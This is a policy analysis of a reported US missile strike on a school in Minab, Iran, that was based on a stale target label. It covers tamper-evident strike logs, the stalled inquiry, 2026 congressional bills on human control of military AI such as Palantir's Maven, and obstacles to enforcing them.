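After a strike on a school, somebody may be tempted to change "did not open the image" to "checked image" in the record. The standard defence is to chain the entries with hashes, short strings that change whenever an entry changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody alters entry 4,012, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4,013. Correcting the stored hash changes entry 4,013, which then no longer matches the hash stored in entry 4,014.

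An administrator with full control could rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain of hashes. To make this detectable, the system could send the latest hash every few minutes to an office outside the command, such as the inspector general's. The hashes would reveal nothing about the targets to that office, but a rewritten log would no longer match them. Honest corrections would be added as new entries beside the old ones.

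Chaining cannot stop people from entering false information or never opening a record. Auditors could catch some missing records by comparing the log with the weapons used. Every Tomahawk has a serial number, so auditors could identify a missile fired without a matching record.

How long to keep the log depends on how late a mistake can come to light. The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The Minab inquiry has lasted longer than that, and the false label is at least ten years old. American agencies may destroy federal records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and there is no time limit for prosecuting a war crime that caused a death. A reasonable rule would be to keep the log of every strike for 25 years, and to keep it permanently if there is a credible report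 of civilian deaths. The history of a database entry should be kept for as long as either the entry or the record of any strike based on it is kept.

Storing the records would cost little. Records of all 13,000 targets from the first 38 days in Iran would fit on one ordinary hard drive at 100 megabytes each, which is enough for the text and a few dozen compressed pictures. Drone video would take far more space.

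### Who could use the record?

| Reader | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Find other targets with the same fault and hold them | They may be judging themselves |
| Military investigators | Establish who saw which warning | They usually report to the chain of command |
| Inspectors general | Compare hundreds of strikes and find patterns | They recommend and cannot order |
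| Congress | Question officials, change the law, withhold money | The majority controls subpoenas |
| Courts | Test an accusation against evidence from the time | US courts rarely hear cases about strikes abroad |
| The public | Check official statements and learn what went wrong | Secrecy |

Commanders need the record within hours, because they may be about to strike another building based on the same error. The system could send them the type of error and the affected targets without naming anyone.

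Inspectors general could count how often officers sign waivers and how often those targets turn out to be wrong, which no investigation of a single strike can do. But agencies can ignore their advice. In May, the Pentagon's watchdog (Department of War Inspector General, 2026) listed ten recommendations as unresolved because the reply on behalf of the Pentagon's AI chief had not fully addressed them. The defense secretary can also block an inspector general's inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, although Congress must be notified.

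A court-martial could use a decision record to distinguish an officer who dismissed a warning from one who never saw it. Foreign victims have much less chance of using it. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, saying that the United States had wrongly linked the plant to chemical weapons and terrorism. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because ruling on it would have meant second-guessing a military decision that the Constitution leaves to the political branches, so a better record would not have changed the outcome.

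The public could receive a short version of the record giving the age of the newest evidence, any warnings and waivers, and what the military has since corrected. An enemy would learn very little about current satellites from knowing that a label was based on a ten-year-old photograph. The presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but the department that made the error normally decides what is secret.

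### What happened to the Minab inquiry

American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school in Minab, according to an account of the unreleased inquiry in *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and that these pointed to the United States. The military had opened a formal investigation by 11 March, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026).

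A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted an initial report in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A US official told Cohen in July that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years.

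That explains some delay, but probably not all of it. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The source for this is Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's story by a small outlet hostile to the administration. By 5 December, there was still no public sign of the report.

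The argument over the missing third stage of the damage assessment is harder to judge. The US official said that this stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. One of Cohen's sources said that it could have, because the assessment would only have supplied evidence, without deciding who was at fault.

If the Pentagon was worried that the Defense Intelligence Agency would be judging its own work, it could have given the images to analysts elsewhere. Cohen's sources suspected another motive. In 2025 the agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and its director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. That is one source's interpretation of their motives, but the earlier dispute makes it plausible.

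Restricting access to the interviews is also defensible, because witnesses who read each other's statements may change their own. Excluding the people whose job is to prevent civilian deaths is harder to defend. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate Minab.

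Congress has had little more success in getting answers. The U.S. Senate letter of 13 July, signed by 25 senators, asked for the full investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. On 24 July, Kaine sent seven questions and asked for answers by 14 August. Neither letter has received a public answer, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the first, was still calling for the report in October, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026).

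Senators have also drafted a defence bill that would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until unredacted civilian-harm investigations are delivered, AP (2026) reported in June. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) put the share withheld at three-quarters and described frustration in both parties.

A decision record could have helped answer only some of Kaine's questions. It might show why the school stayed on the target list, if it included the analyst's 2019 note and the later reviews. But four of the seven questions are about the inquiry itself: when the report will come out, where it is in the review, who still has to sign it and by what criteria. An inquiry needs its own log, with a deadline and the name of whoever is holding the draft. Congress could receive that log without seeing any intelligence.

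In July, Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report", and suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. A protected record could settle much of this, including which building the missile was aimed at and what officers knew about that building, though it might not show what they were thinking.

### The comparison with flight recorders

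Aviation has dealt with some of these problems for decades. Airliners carry recorders that keep running whether or not the crew wants them to, and after a crash, investigators rather than the airline hold the data. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. NASA also collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and removes their names before sharing the lessons.

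After a serious crash, the US Air Force separates learning from blame by using two boards. A safety board takes statements in confidence and looks for ways to prevent another accident, and a second board prepares findings for publication. Central Command could have used the same arrangement after Minab to warn planners about old labels on the edges of bases without sharing anyone's interview.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. A flight recorder records speed and altitude automatically, but an officer has to write the reason for a waiver and may write something meaningless. Airlines and their regulators also want every flight to land safely, whereas an armed force is trying to destroy targets and has an enemy who would read its published reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is independent of both the airlines and the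 aviation regulator, but no such body investigates American air strikes.

Aviation's promises of leniency do not fully apply to targeting either. Its reporting scheme can spare a pilot a penalty for an accidental violation, but not for a deliberate one. An analyst who misread a schoolyard in 2016 could reasonably expect similar leniency, but an officer who saw the warning and signed the waiver would have a much weaker claim to it.

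## What would the bills before the US Congress change?

In June and July 2026, members of Congress introduced four bills on human control over military AI. None of the three Senate bills sets a maximum age for the intelligence behind a target, and the sponsors' announcement of the House bill does not mention one. Two of the bills would require records of how targets were chosen. It is doubtful whether all four bills cover the software that planners use to choose targets.

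On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. All four senators are Democrats. Republican Tom Barrett and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs are sponsoring the House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Jacobs' office announced it on 17 July in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

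Bills like these seldom become law by themselves. They usually have the best chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The armed services committees of both chambers put AI rules in their drafts for 2027.

| Bill | Records of each target decision | Data quality | Human review | Exceptions | If the Pentagon does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
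| HALO Act | Yes | Feedback to operators on the data's quality and sufficiency | A designated commander has the final decision | Listed systems, including those that are not weapons | It must stop using the system and report to Congress |
| Kelly | Yes, as far as practicable | Nothing specific | People can supervise and intervene | No formal waiver, but broad qualifiers | Uncertified autonomous weapons stay out of service; nothing for other software |
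| Coons-Reed | No | Monitoring of changes in data inputs | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Listed systems; an official can waive a legal review | No stated penalty |
| Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs | None announced | Reportedly a non-AI source for AI-generated targets | A person takes part in intentionally lethal strikes | None announced | None announced |

### Would the bills cover Maven?

The HALO Act probably would not cover the Maven Smart System. Maven fits the part of the Act's definition that covers systems using AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". But the system must also be an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and a later section exempts systems that are not weapons, which probably includes Maven. Another exemption covers systems whose only purpose is to identify possible targets, but Maven would not qualify for it because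 it does more than that.

Schiff's bill, like Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's current autonomy policy, defines semi-autonomous weapons to include functions that point out targets to operators and rank them. The Pentagon could use that definition to argue that the bill covers Maven, but it could more easily argue that the bill does not.

The HALO Act's sections on whistleblowers and reports to Congress would still apply to Maven, because the act's exemptions do not cover them. Anyone who uses AI for military or intelligence purposes could report concerns confidentially. Twice a year, the Pentagon would have to send Congress after-action reports on significant uses of AI, with a detailed account of any critical incident that killed or injured civilians. If Maven helped put the Minab school on the strike list, the strike should have appeared in such a report had the act been in force.

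The Coons-Reed bill applies to autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", but exempts systems that are not weapons. That exemption appears in a list of "categories of autonomous weapon systems", where a system that isn't a weapon doesn't belong. Pentagon lawyers could argue that the exemption removes Maven from the bill, or that the list concerns only weapons and the bill still covers Maven.

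Coons and Reed also sort systems into two levels of risk. A weapon belongs in the higher level if its failure would endanger human life. Other AI belongs there if it uses protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission that the AI serves. Danger to civilians is not a criterion for other AI, so a program that recommends a strike on a school could rank as lower risk if the rest of the campaign went well. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the only extra duty for higher-risk software is a privacy assessment.

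Kelly's bill has the widest coverage of the three. It applies to any autonomous weapon or AI capability that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, which on a plain reading includes Maven. But it does not define what counts as an AI capability, and its title and many of its clauses mention only weapon systems, so one could argue for a narrower reading.

The House committee's draft of the defence act has the clearest wording. As quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", and it names target development as an example. This clearly includes Maven. The draft would regulate the software indirectly. Section 1513 would direct the Pentagon to revise its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, with requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditability,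 according to the official summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The summary also mentions "rapid revalidation" of AI systems, but not of target records. The Pentagon could retest Maven after every update and still leave a torpedo workshop's entry untouched for ten years. Section 1513 would allow the Pentagon to include a data-freshness rule in the new policy but would not require it.

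The main rule in the Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs bill would prohibit intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons without human oversight or a human decision-maker. It would probably not have affected the Minab strike, because people approved the target and sent a missile to coordinates they had chosen.

### What would the records show?

Schiff's and Kelly's bills use almost the same wording for their record-keeping rules. Both would require the military to record target selection data, the "decision logic" and the actions of human operators in enough detail for someone to review compliance after an attack. Schiff's bill would also require records of the actions of the commander designated as accountable.

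In the hypothetical case of the trade school still listed as a torpedo workshop, this requirement should preserve the analyst's question to the language model, the recommendation, the waiver and the approval. It might not preserve the 2016 photograph of the torpedo trailers. The software read the database entry, so the Pentagon could reasonably count the entry as "target selection data" and leave out the photograph. An investigator would then learn that the software relied on an old label but not why an analyst had chosen it. Requiring the source and date of every item would close this gap.

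A separate clause in Schiff's bill comes closer to provenance tracking. It requires that authorised staff be able to audit a system's data sources "to the greatest extent possible". An auditor might then be able to trace the entry back to the photograph, but only if somebody had linked the two.

Both bills require records for reviews after an engagement, so the Pentagon could discard the files on targets that reviewers rejected. Neither sets a minimum period for keeping records or gives anyone outside the Pentagon access to the records themselves.

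The Coons-Reed bill would require an annual report to Congress but no records of individual target decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee added a requirement for such records to its version of the defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely followed Coons and Reed but took substantial parts from Kelly's bill, and the Republican majority accepted the result. Covered systems would have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". If the committee also kept the Coons-Reed exemption for systems that are not weapons, the rule might apply to a drone but not to the software that selects its targets.

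### What do they say about old data?

The HALO Act has the most useful clause on data quality, which would require systems to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". If the Pentagon counts age as part of quality, an officer looking at the trade school should see that the evidence of torpedo repair dates from 2016.

The feedback that Schiff's clause requires is only a warning, and the Pentagon could satisfy the clause with an amber symbol beside the target's name. If CNN's sources are right, commanders received warnings about old Iranian target data before the Minab strike and went ahead. The bill would need another provision to require a hard stop that blocks the strike.

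Coons and Reed's bill would instead require officials to verify, before a system enters service, that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could make it fail. This would help if a new satellite produced pictures that Maven could not read properly. A stale record is harder to catch this way because the data input stays the same when the building changes. The Pentagon could treat the building's conversion from workshop to school as a change in the "operational environment", but it would still need a way to notice the conversion, which is the problem a freshness check is meant to solve.

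Kelly's bill requires information about a system's status and decision logic but does not mention the quality of its data. The bill's training rules might help indirectly, because operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand. A skilled analyst who looked at a recent image might well recognise a schoolyard, but the bill does not require anyone to look at one.

### Checking with a source other than AI

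The Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs bill would reportedly also require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. The sponsors do not mention this requirement in their announcement.

Such a rule would work best at catching targets that do not exist or that software has misidentified. If a program marks a row of lorries as missile launchers, an analyst who has to find separate evidence, such as a report from someone nearby, may discover that they are milk tankers.

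It would do much less about an old label. The trade school would pass, because none of the evidence from 2016 came from AI.

The Pentagon would also have to decide when a target counts as AI-generated. The building at Minab was labeled a military site before Maven existed, but the software reportedly recommended the strike. The rule would not have applied there if "AI-generated" covers only sites that software first proposed as military. A definition that also includes old targets that software selects or ranks would extend the rule to much of a modern strike list.

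The other source could be hard to define too. A human analyst who studies a satellite picture in which Maven has already drawn a yellow box around a building isn't making a fully independent check. A better rule would require evidence that is recent, does not derive from the software's output, and shows how people use the site now. It would not matter much whether AI helped to find that evidence. For example, the trade school's website, even if a program found it, would give the officer a better reason to stop than a human clerk's confirmation of the old code.

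The five-year limit makes sense because the technology changes so quickly. Congress would learn more in those five years if the Pentagon had to count how often the second source contradicted the first.

### Qualifiers, waivers and penalties

Kelly's bill applies its design requirements "to the maximum extent practicable". This qualifier should not weaken the record-keeping duty much, because Maven could log most steps automatically. It gives the Pentagon more leeway to fall short of the requirements when an officer has two minutes to approve a strike on a moving launcher.

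Three of Kelly's six design requirements have a second qualifier, "when appropriate given system design". These three cover whether people can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The qualifier is risky because the designer influences whether the requirements apply. A contractor could build a system that nobody can stop in flight, then argue that a stop control was not appropriate for that design. The record-keeping rule does not have this second qualifier.

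The Coons-Reed bill would let the under secretary for research temporarily waive a system's updated legal review because of a real conflict or a compelling national interest. The text allows this "for longer than one year". This may be an error for "no longer than one year", since temporary waivers normally have a maximum length, but the bill as written sets none. Like the waivers in Directive 3000.09, this one applies to the approval of a system, not of a strike.

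Under the same bill, a successful review would be valid for three years and would also cover a "substantially similar" version of the system. Maven reportedly changed in dozens of ways within months of the Minab strike. The bill requires testing after such changes, but officials would have to decide when the software had changed enough to need a new full review.

Schiff's bill has no general waiver. It would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, however much AI contributed. This could make responsibility clearer, but the bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For a system used across the Middle East, that could be the head of Central Command, who can't examine the evidence for hundreds of targets a day. The officer who approves each target should also be named.

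Schiff also proposes the strongest consequence for non-compliance. The HALO Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the defense secretary would then have another 180 days to review the covered systems already in use. The secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system that failed. But the plan for fixing such a system must include any justification for continuing to use it in the meantime, and another section calls for regular reports on non-compliant systems that remain in service. A secretary could use these passages to argue that a failed system may stay in use. The bill should state whether it may, for how long, and who decides.

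Kelly's bill would keep an autonomous weapon out of service unless the Pentagon's director of operational testing certified it. The rule covers weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, so Maven would not need certification. The director's office may also struggle to do the work, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

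None of the three Senate bills creates a penalty for an officer who approves a strike based on old evidence, though military law could still apply. The bills regulate systems much more than individual decisions.

The travel-budget clause in the Senate committee's defence bill would put more direct pressure on the Pentagon over Minab, because it would withhold travel money from Hegseth's office until the office handed over the report. The clause would not make the data used in future strikes more up to date.

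### A repository for incidents and near misses

Kelly's bill gives the most detail on how the Pentagon should collect reports of AI mistakes. Units would report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Analysts would look for patterns and share the lessons across the department, and Congress would receive a classified briefing at least twice a year. Kelly wants the Pentagon to copy aviation safety reporting where practicable.

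Reports of near misses, in which reviewers stopped a mistaken strike, could be the most valuable part of the repository. In the earlier example with invented rates, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and human reviewers caught 12. A repository limited to completed strikes would hold at most eight of those errors, and fewer if nobody found out what was in some of the buildings. Including near misses would add the other 12, with the evidence that led reviewers to reject them. If seven of those 12 came from old records of buildings at the edges of bases, planners could start checking similar records the same week.

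Units may not report such cases, though. If Maven recommends a school because the official database lists it as a naval building, Palantir can say the software worked correctly, and an officer may file the case as an intelligence error. Kelly's wording should still cover the case, since no commander intended to choose a school. A separate category for wrong or outdated input data would make clear that such cases can be reported.

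Schiff's bill and both committees' defence drafts each propose a reporting system. Under Schiff's bill, the testing office would run the repository. The House version, section 1501, would cover incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation, and would require the Pentagon to fix problems as well as track them. Because all three texts share this proposal, it looks more likely to win agreement than a limit on the age of intelligence.

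The Kelly bill would also create an office for preventing and responding to civilian harm within the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It would oversee how planners consider civilians when choosing targets and would coordinate investigations. This could restore some of the work lost in the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre. The bill sets no minimum staff or budget, so a later secretary could keep the office with almost no staff.

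### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters of the House bill mostly argue that machines cannot take moral responsibility for killing. Beyer says they cannot "be held accountable for mistakes, war crimes, or catastrophic escalation". That is a strong argument against weapons that choose their own targets, but it is less relevant to Minab, where people could have refused the recommendation. Two other supporters raise concerns closer to the problem at Minab. Jacobs warns of "calculations made on faulty data", and Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War mentions bad data and "rubber-stamp approvals".

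*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged lawmakers to use the defence act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Putting rules in a statute also makes them harder to undo. President Trump replaced the previous administration's AI memorandum without Congress, but a later president would need Congress to repeal a law.

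Bill Bender, the retired general who wants Congress to oversee AI in planning, also worries that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and lead to missed opportunities. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. This is a good objection to rules based on what AI can do today. A law requiring a person to redraw every box around a tank could soon waste thousands of hours, and might increase errors if the software had become better than people at the job.

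The objection is weaker against a freshness rule, because a new model does not make a ten-year-old photograph better evidence of a building's current use. Better AI would make the rule easier to follow, since software could search new images and local websites faster and leave analysts with the doubtful cases.

Congress could require the Pentagon to limit how old evidence can be for each kind of target, block approval when the evidence is too old, and record every waiver. Writing a fixed number of days into the statute would be a mistake, because the right limit depends on the kind of target. The Pentagon could send the limits to Congress in secret, so that an enemy would not learn how often American forces have to look at a site.

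Delay would still be a problem for urgent targets, though the bills make some allowance for it. Schiff's bill, for example, exempts some defences against incoming missiles when there is no time for a person to approve each interception and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt.

Coons and Reed try to satisfy both sides by making it official policy to "maximize uses" of AI under rigorous human oversight. The House committee's draft makes a similar compromise, with a section just before the one on targeting that would speed up the introduction of new AI models. The two aims can coexist only if the Pentagon hires enough people for oversight to keep up with the faster pace.

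### What happened to the defence bill?

The House committee kept section 1513 in the draft it approved, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 on 10 June, after a closed session (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

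The Senate bill then stalled. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 for a motion to move towards debating it, but the motion needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with one that only a Senate committee had approved.

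On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page negotiated text of the defence authorisation bill, which was not yet law that evening. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version will probably pass.

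The committee drafts don't reliably show what the final version requires on targeting, because negotiators can change a provision considerably while keeping its subject. For example, the House draft had a section on "budget review and certification" for military research, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one on "budget review and guidance". A similar change to section 1513 could turn a requirement into advice. The House draft put its sections on targeting policy and AI incidents in Title XV, on cyberspace, so the final version of that title and the joint explanatory statement should show whether those rules survived. The Senate's rules on target records could be in another title.

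The four stand-alone bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless the defence act includes their provisions, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

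## Why would these requirements be hard to enforce?

When missiles hit the school in Minab, American commanders already had a duty to verify targets, and their software had reportedly warned them about old data. Under a new law, commanders would still face the same pressure to act quickly. Safeguards can also be lost quickly. Much of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme disappeared within months, even though Congress had made part of it compulsory.

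### The civilian-harm programme

In August 2022, after news reports about botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, which it meant to finish by September 2025. Specialists in the commands would map where civilians lived, challenge assumptions about targets and investigate reported deaths. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and collect lessons from past mistakes.

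By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose author works for the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) puts the number at about 200. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, judged most of the objectives mostly complete by February 2025. But the programme was behind schedule even before it was cut. The committee running it had taken until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and people who tested the planned database of civilian harm found it unusable.

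That February, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or shrinking the centre. In March, staff learned that their offices would close, as Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. The law is still in force, but the Pentagon cut back the work without waiting for Congress to respond. The committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and commands moved specialists to other jobs. As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a formal decision on the proposals.

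The centre's figures below come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and the budget figures from Just Security.

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 160 to 200 people | About a tenth of that |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |
| Money | $72.8 million, the Pentagon's estimate of what the plan needed | $11.6 million for 2026; apparently none requested for 2027 |

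Defence officials told the Daily Herald that the aim was to let commanders concentrate on "lethality". In September 2025 Hegseth told generals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". An Army official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) described the change as streamlining, but another called it "strategic sidelining". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the centre and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction".

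A new administration may change priorities. A central office can also duplicate what lawyers and targeting staff already do, but the commands do not seem to have found its work redundant. Some were paying for analysts out of their own budgets to replace it (Bowman and Brumfiel, 2026). Officials at the commands and on the Joint Staff told the inspector general that the cuts increased the risk to civilians, American forces and the mission.

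A statute may not be enough to protect such safeguards. Congress had already required both the centre and a civilian-harm policy by law. The committee, the database and most of the posts in the commands rested only on policy and budgets, and they were soon gone. The statute kept the centre open, but with nine people. Colby argued that the Pentagon was complying because the centre still had full-time staff and a senior official was in charge of the policy. The DoD Inspector General replied that the law also lists tasks they must perform, and asked for a plan to comply, which Colby considered unnecessary.

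Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary in May 2026, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." There is no sign that anyone has been penalized. The Pentagon could comply with a law requiring a "data-freshness office" by assigning one officer to it. A law that forbids approving a target without a recent check would be much harder to satisfy in name only, especially if Congress also set a minimum staff and protected the funding for it.

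### Waivers under pressure

Some targets will need a waiver, but the people who can grant one usually want the strike to go ahead. The US Navy had a similar problem in peacetime. In 2017 two destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Congress's audit office found that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired by that June, more than five times the share two years earlier. Commanders had kept the ships sailing by accepting written plans for managing the risk in place of the missing training. Each exception probably looked reasonable to an officer with too few ships. After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing exceptions and moved approval of new ones to a higher headquarters.

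Targeting waivers could pile up in the same way, so the officer who signs them should not work for the team that has to fill the strike list. It would also help to cap waivers at, say, 2 per cent of a day's targets. With 1,000 targets and 200 stale records, the commander would have to choose the 20 that matter most that day and leave the other 180 for analysts to check. The cap could be too low in an emergency, so a more senior official should be able to raise it in writing, with automatic notice to the inspector general.

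Commanders could also avoid waivers by changing the settings. If somebody raises the age limit for data on buildings near towns from seven days to ten years, the software will block almost no targets and nobody will have to sign a waiver. The system should therefore treat a looser limit as a waiver for every target it affects.

### Too few analysts and images

Rechecking a thousand targets would take about 50 analysts for a week, which a large military can provide if it has trained them in advance. Fourteen Pentagon organisations told the inspector general that they had struggled to hire and train people for civilian-harm work. Civilian hiring was slow, and the military had no career track for the work and no standard way to identify people with the right skills. A command cannot fix this in the last week before a war. It could train reservists to read images of foreign towns, and it could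 limit a war plan to the number of targets its analysts can check.

Sharp satellite images are also scarce. The American company Planet photographs nearly all the world's land every day, but each pixel covers about three metres. This shows a new building, but a painted playground might be only a coloured smudge. Satellites that take much sharper images have to be pointed at chosen places, and in wartime the search for missile launchers will usually take priority over checking buildings. The best remedy is to buy sharp images of buildings whose use is uncertain in peacetime, when there is less competition for the satellites.

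Software can do part of the work. The civilian-protection centre built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. But that figure comes from the centre's own report and doesn't measure accuracy, and the centre has lost most of the people who could check the results. The assistant would be very useful if it gave analysts more time for doubtful sites, but if it replaced the analysts, a mistake stated with confidence might reach a commander without anyone checking it.

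### Secrecy

Officials refused to let even the Pentagon inspector general's staff watch a meeting of the civilian-harm committee or open the software that tracked its progress.

The information needed to enforce these requirements may sometimes not exist. When the monitoring group Airwars asked about a death in the February 2024 American strikes on Iraq and Syria, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If no record exists, the military cannot compare how often strikes go wrong with and without AI. Adding a field to each decision record for whether AI was used would make that comparison possible.

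Public totals are also hard to check. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars had tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen alone that spring. Some of those reports may be wrong, so the gap does not prove concealment. An outsider would need to know which incidents the Pentagon rejected, and why, to settle the difference.

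Congress could give cleared auditors a legal right to open the targeting logs without asking the office they are auditing. The Pentagon could also publish the number of waivers each quarter and how many of the targets they covered later proved to be wrong.

### The agency, the command and the contractor

At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old label, Central Command had a duty to verify it, and Palantir's software reportedly recommended the target, so each organization can blame another.

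Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation with an overstated headline. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had to provide.

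Palantir has a good case that it should not have to answer for a wrong function code in the official database, because it cannot correct that database. It has a weaker case that it should not have to answer for failing to find deficiencies in future strikes. Since Minab, it has added functions to Maven that "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed", and the military will now reasonably expect them to work.

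A contract could make Palantir responsible for what its Maven software does with the data. Maven would have to show the date of the evidence behind every recommended target, search all connected sources for contradictions, and keep its logs and old model versions. Palantir would have to report serious faults within a day and let government auditors inspect the system.

The military could test the search by planting 200 stale records that are contradicted by sources Maven can access. The contract might require the software to find 90 per cent of them and wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of sound records. If Maven failed, the Pentagon would withhold part of the fee until Palantir fixed the fault at its own expense.

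The government should control the hard stop, because Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to avoid suppliers that can disable military systems. Palantir could build it, but military officials would set the limits and sign the waivers.

Victims are unlikely to be able to enforce these requirements in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because the law bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime. The Pentagon is therefore the main body able to hold a targeting contractor to its promises, and it may hesitate to punish a supplier it still depends on.

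Somebody independent of both should therefore run the tests, and the obvious choice is the Pentagon's operational testing office. But in May 2025, even before the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget, Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff from 94 to 46, saying this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would require the office to check that military AI works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. With so few people, the office would probably have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

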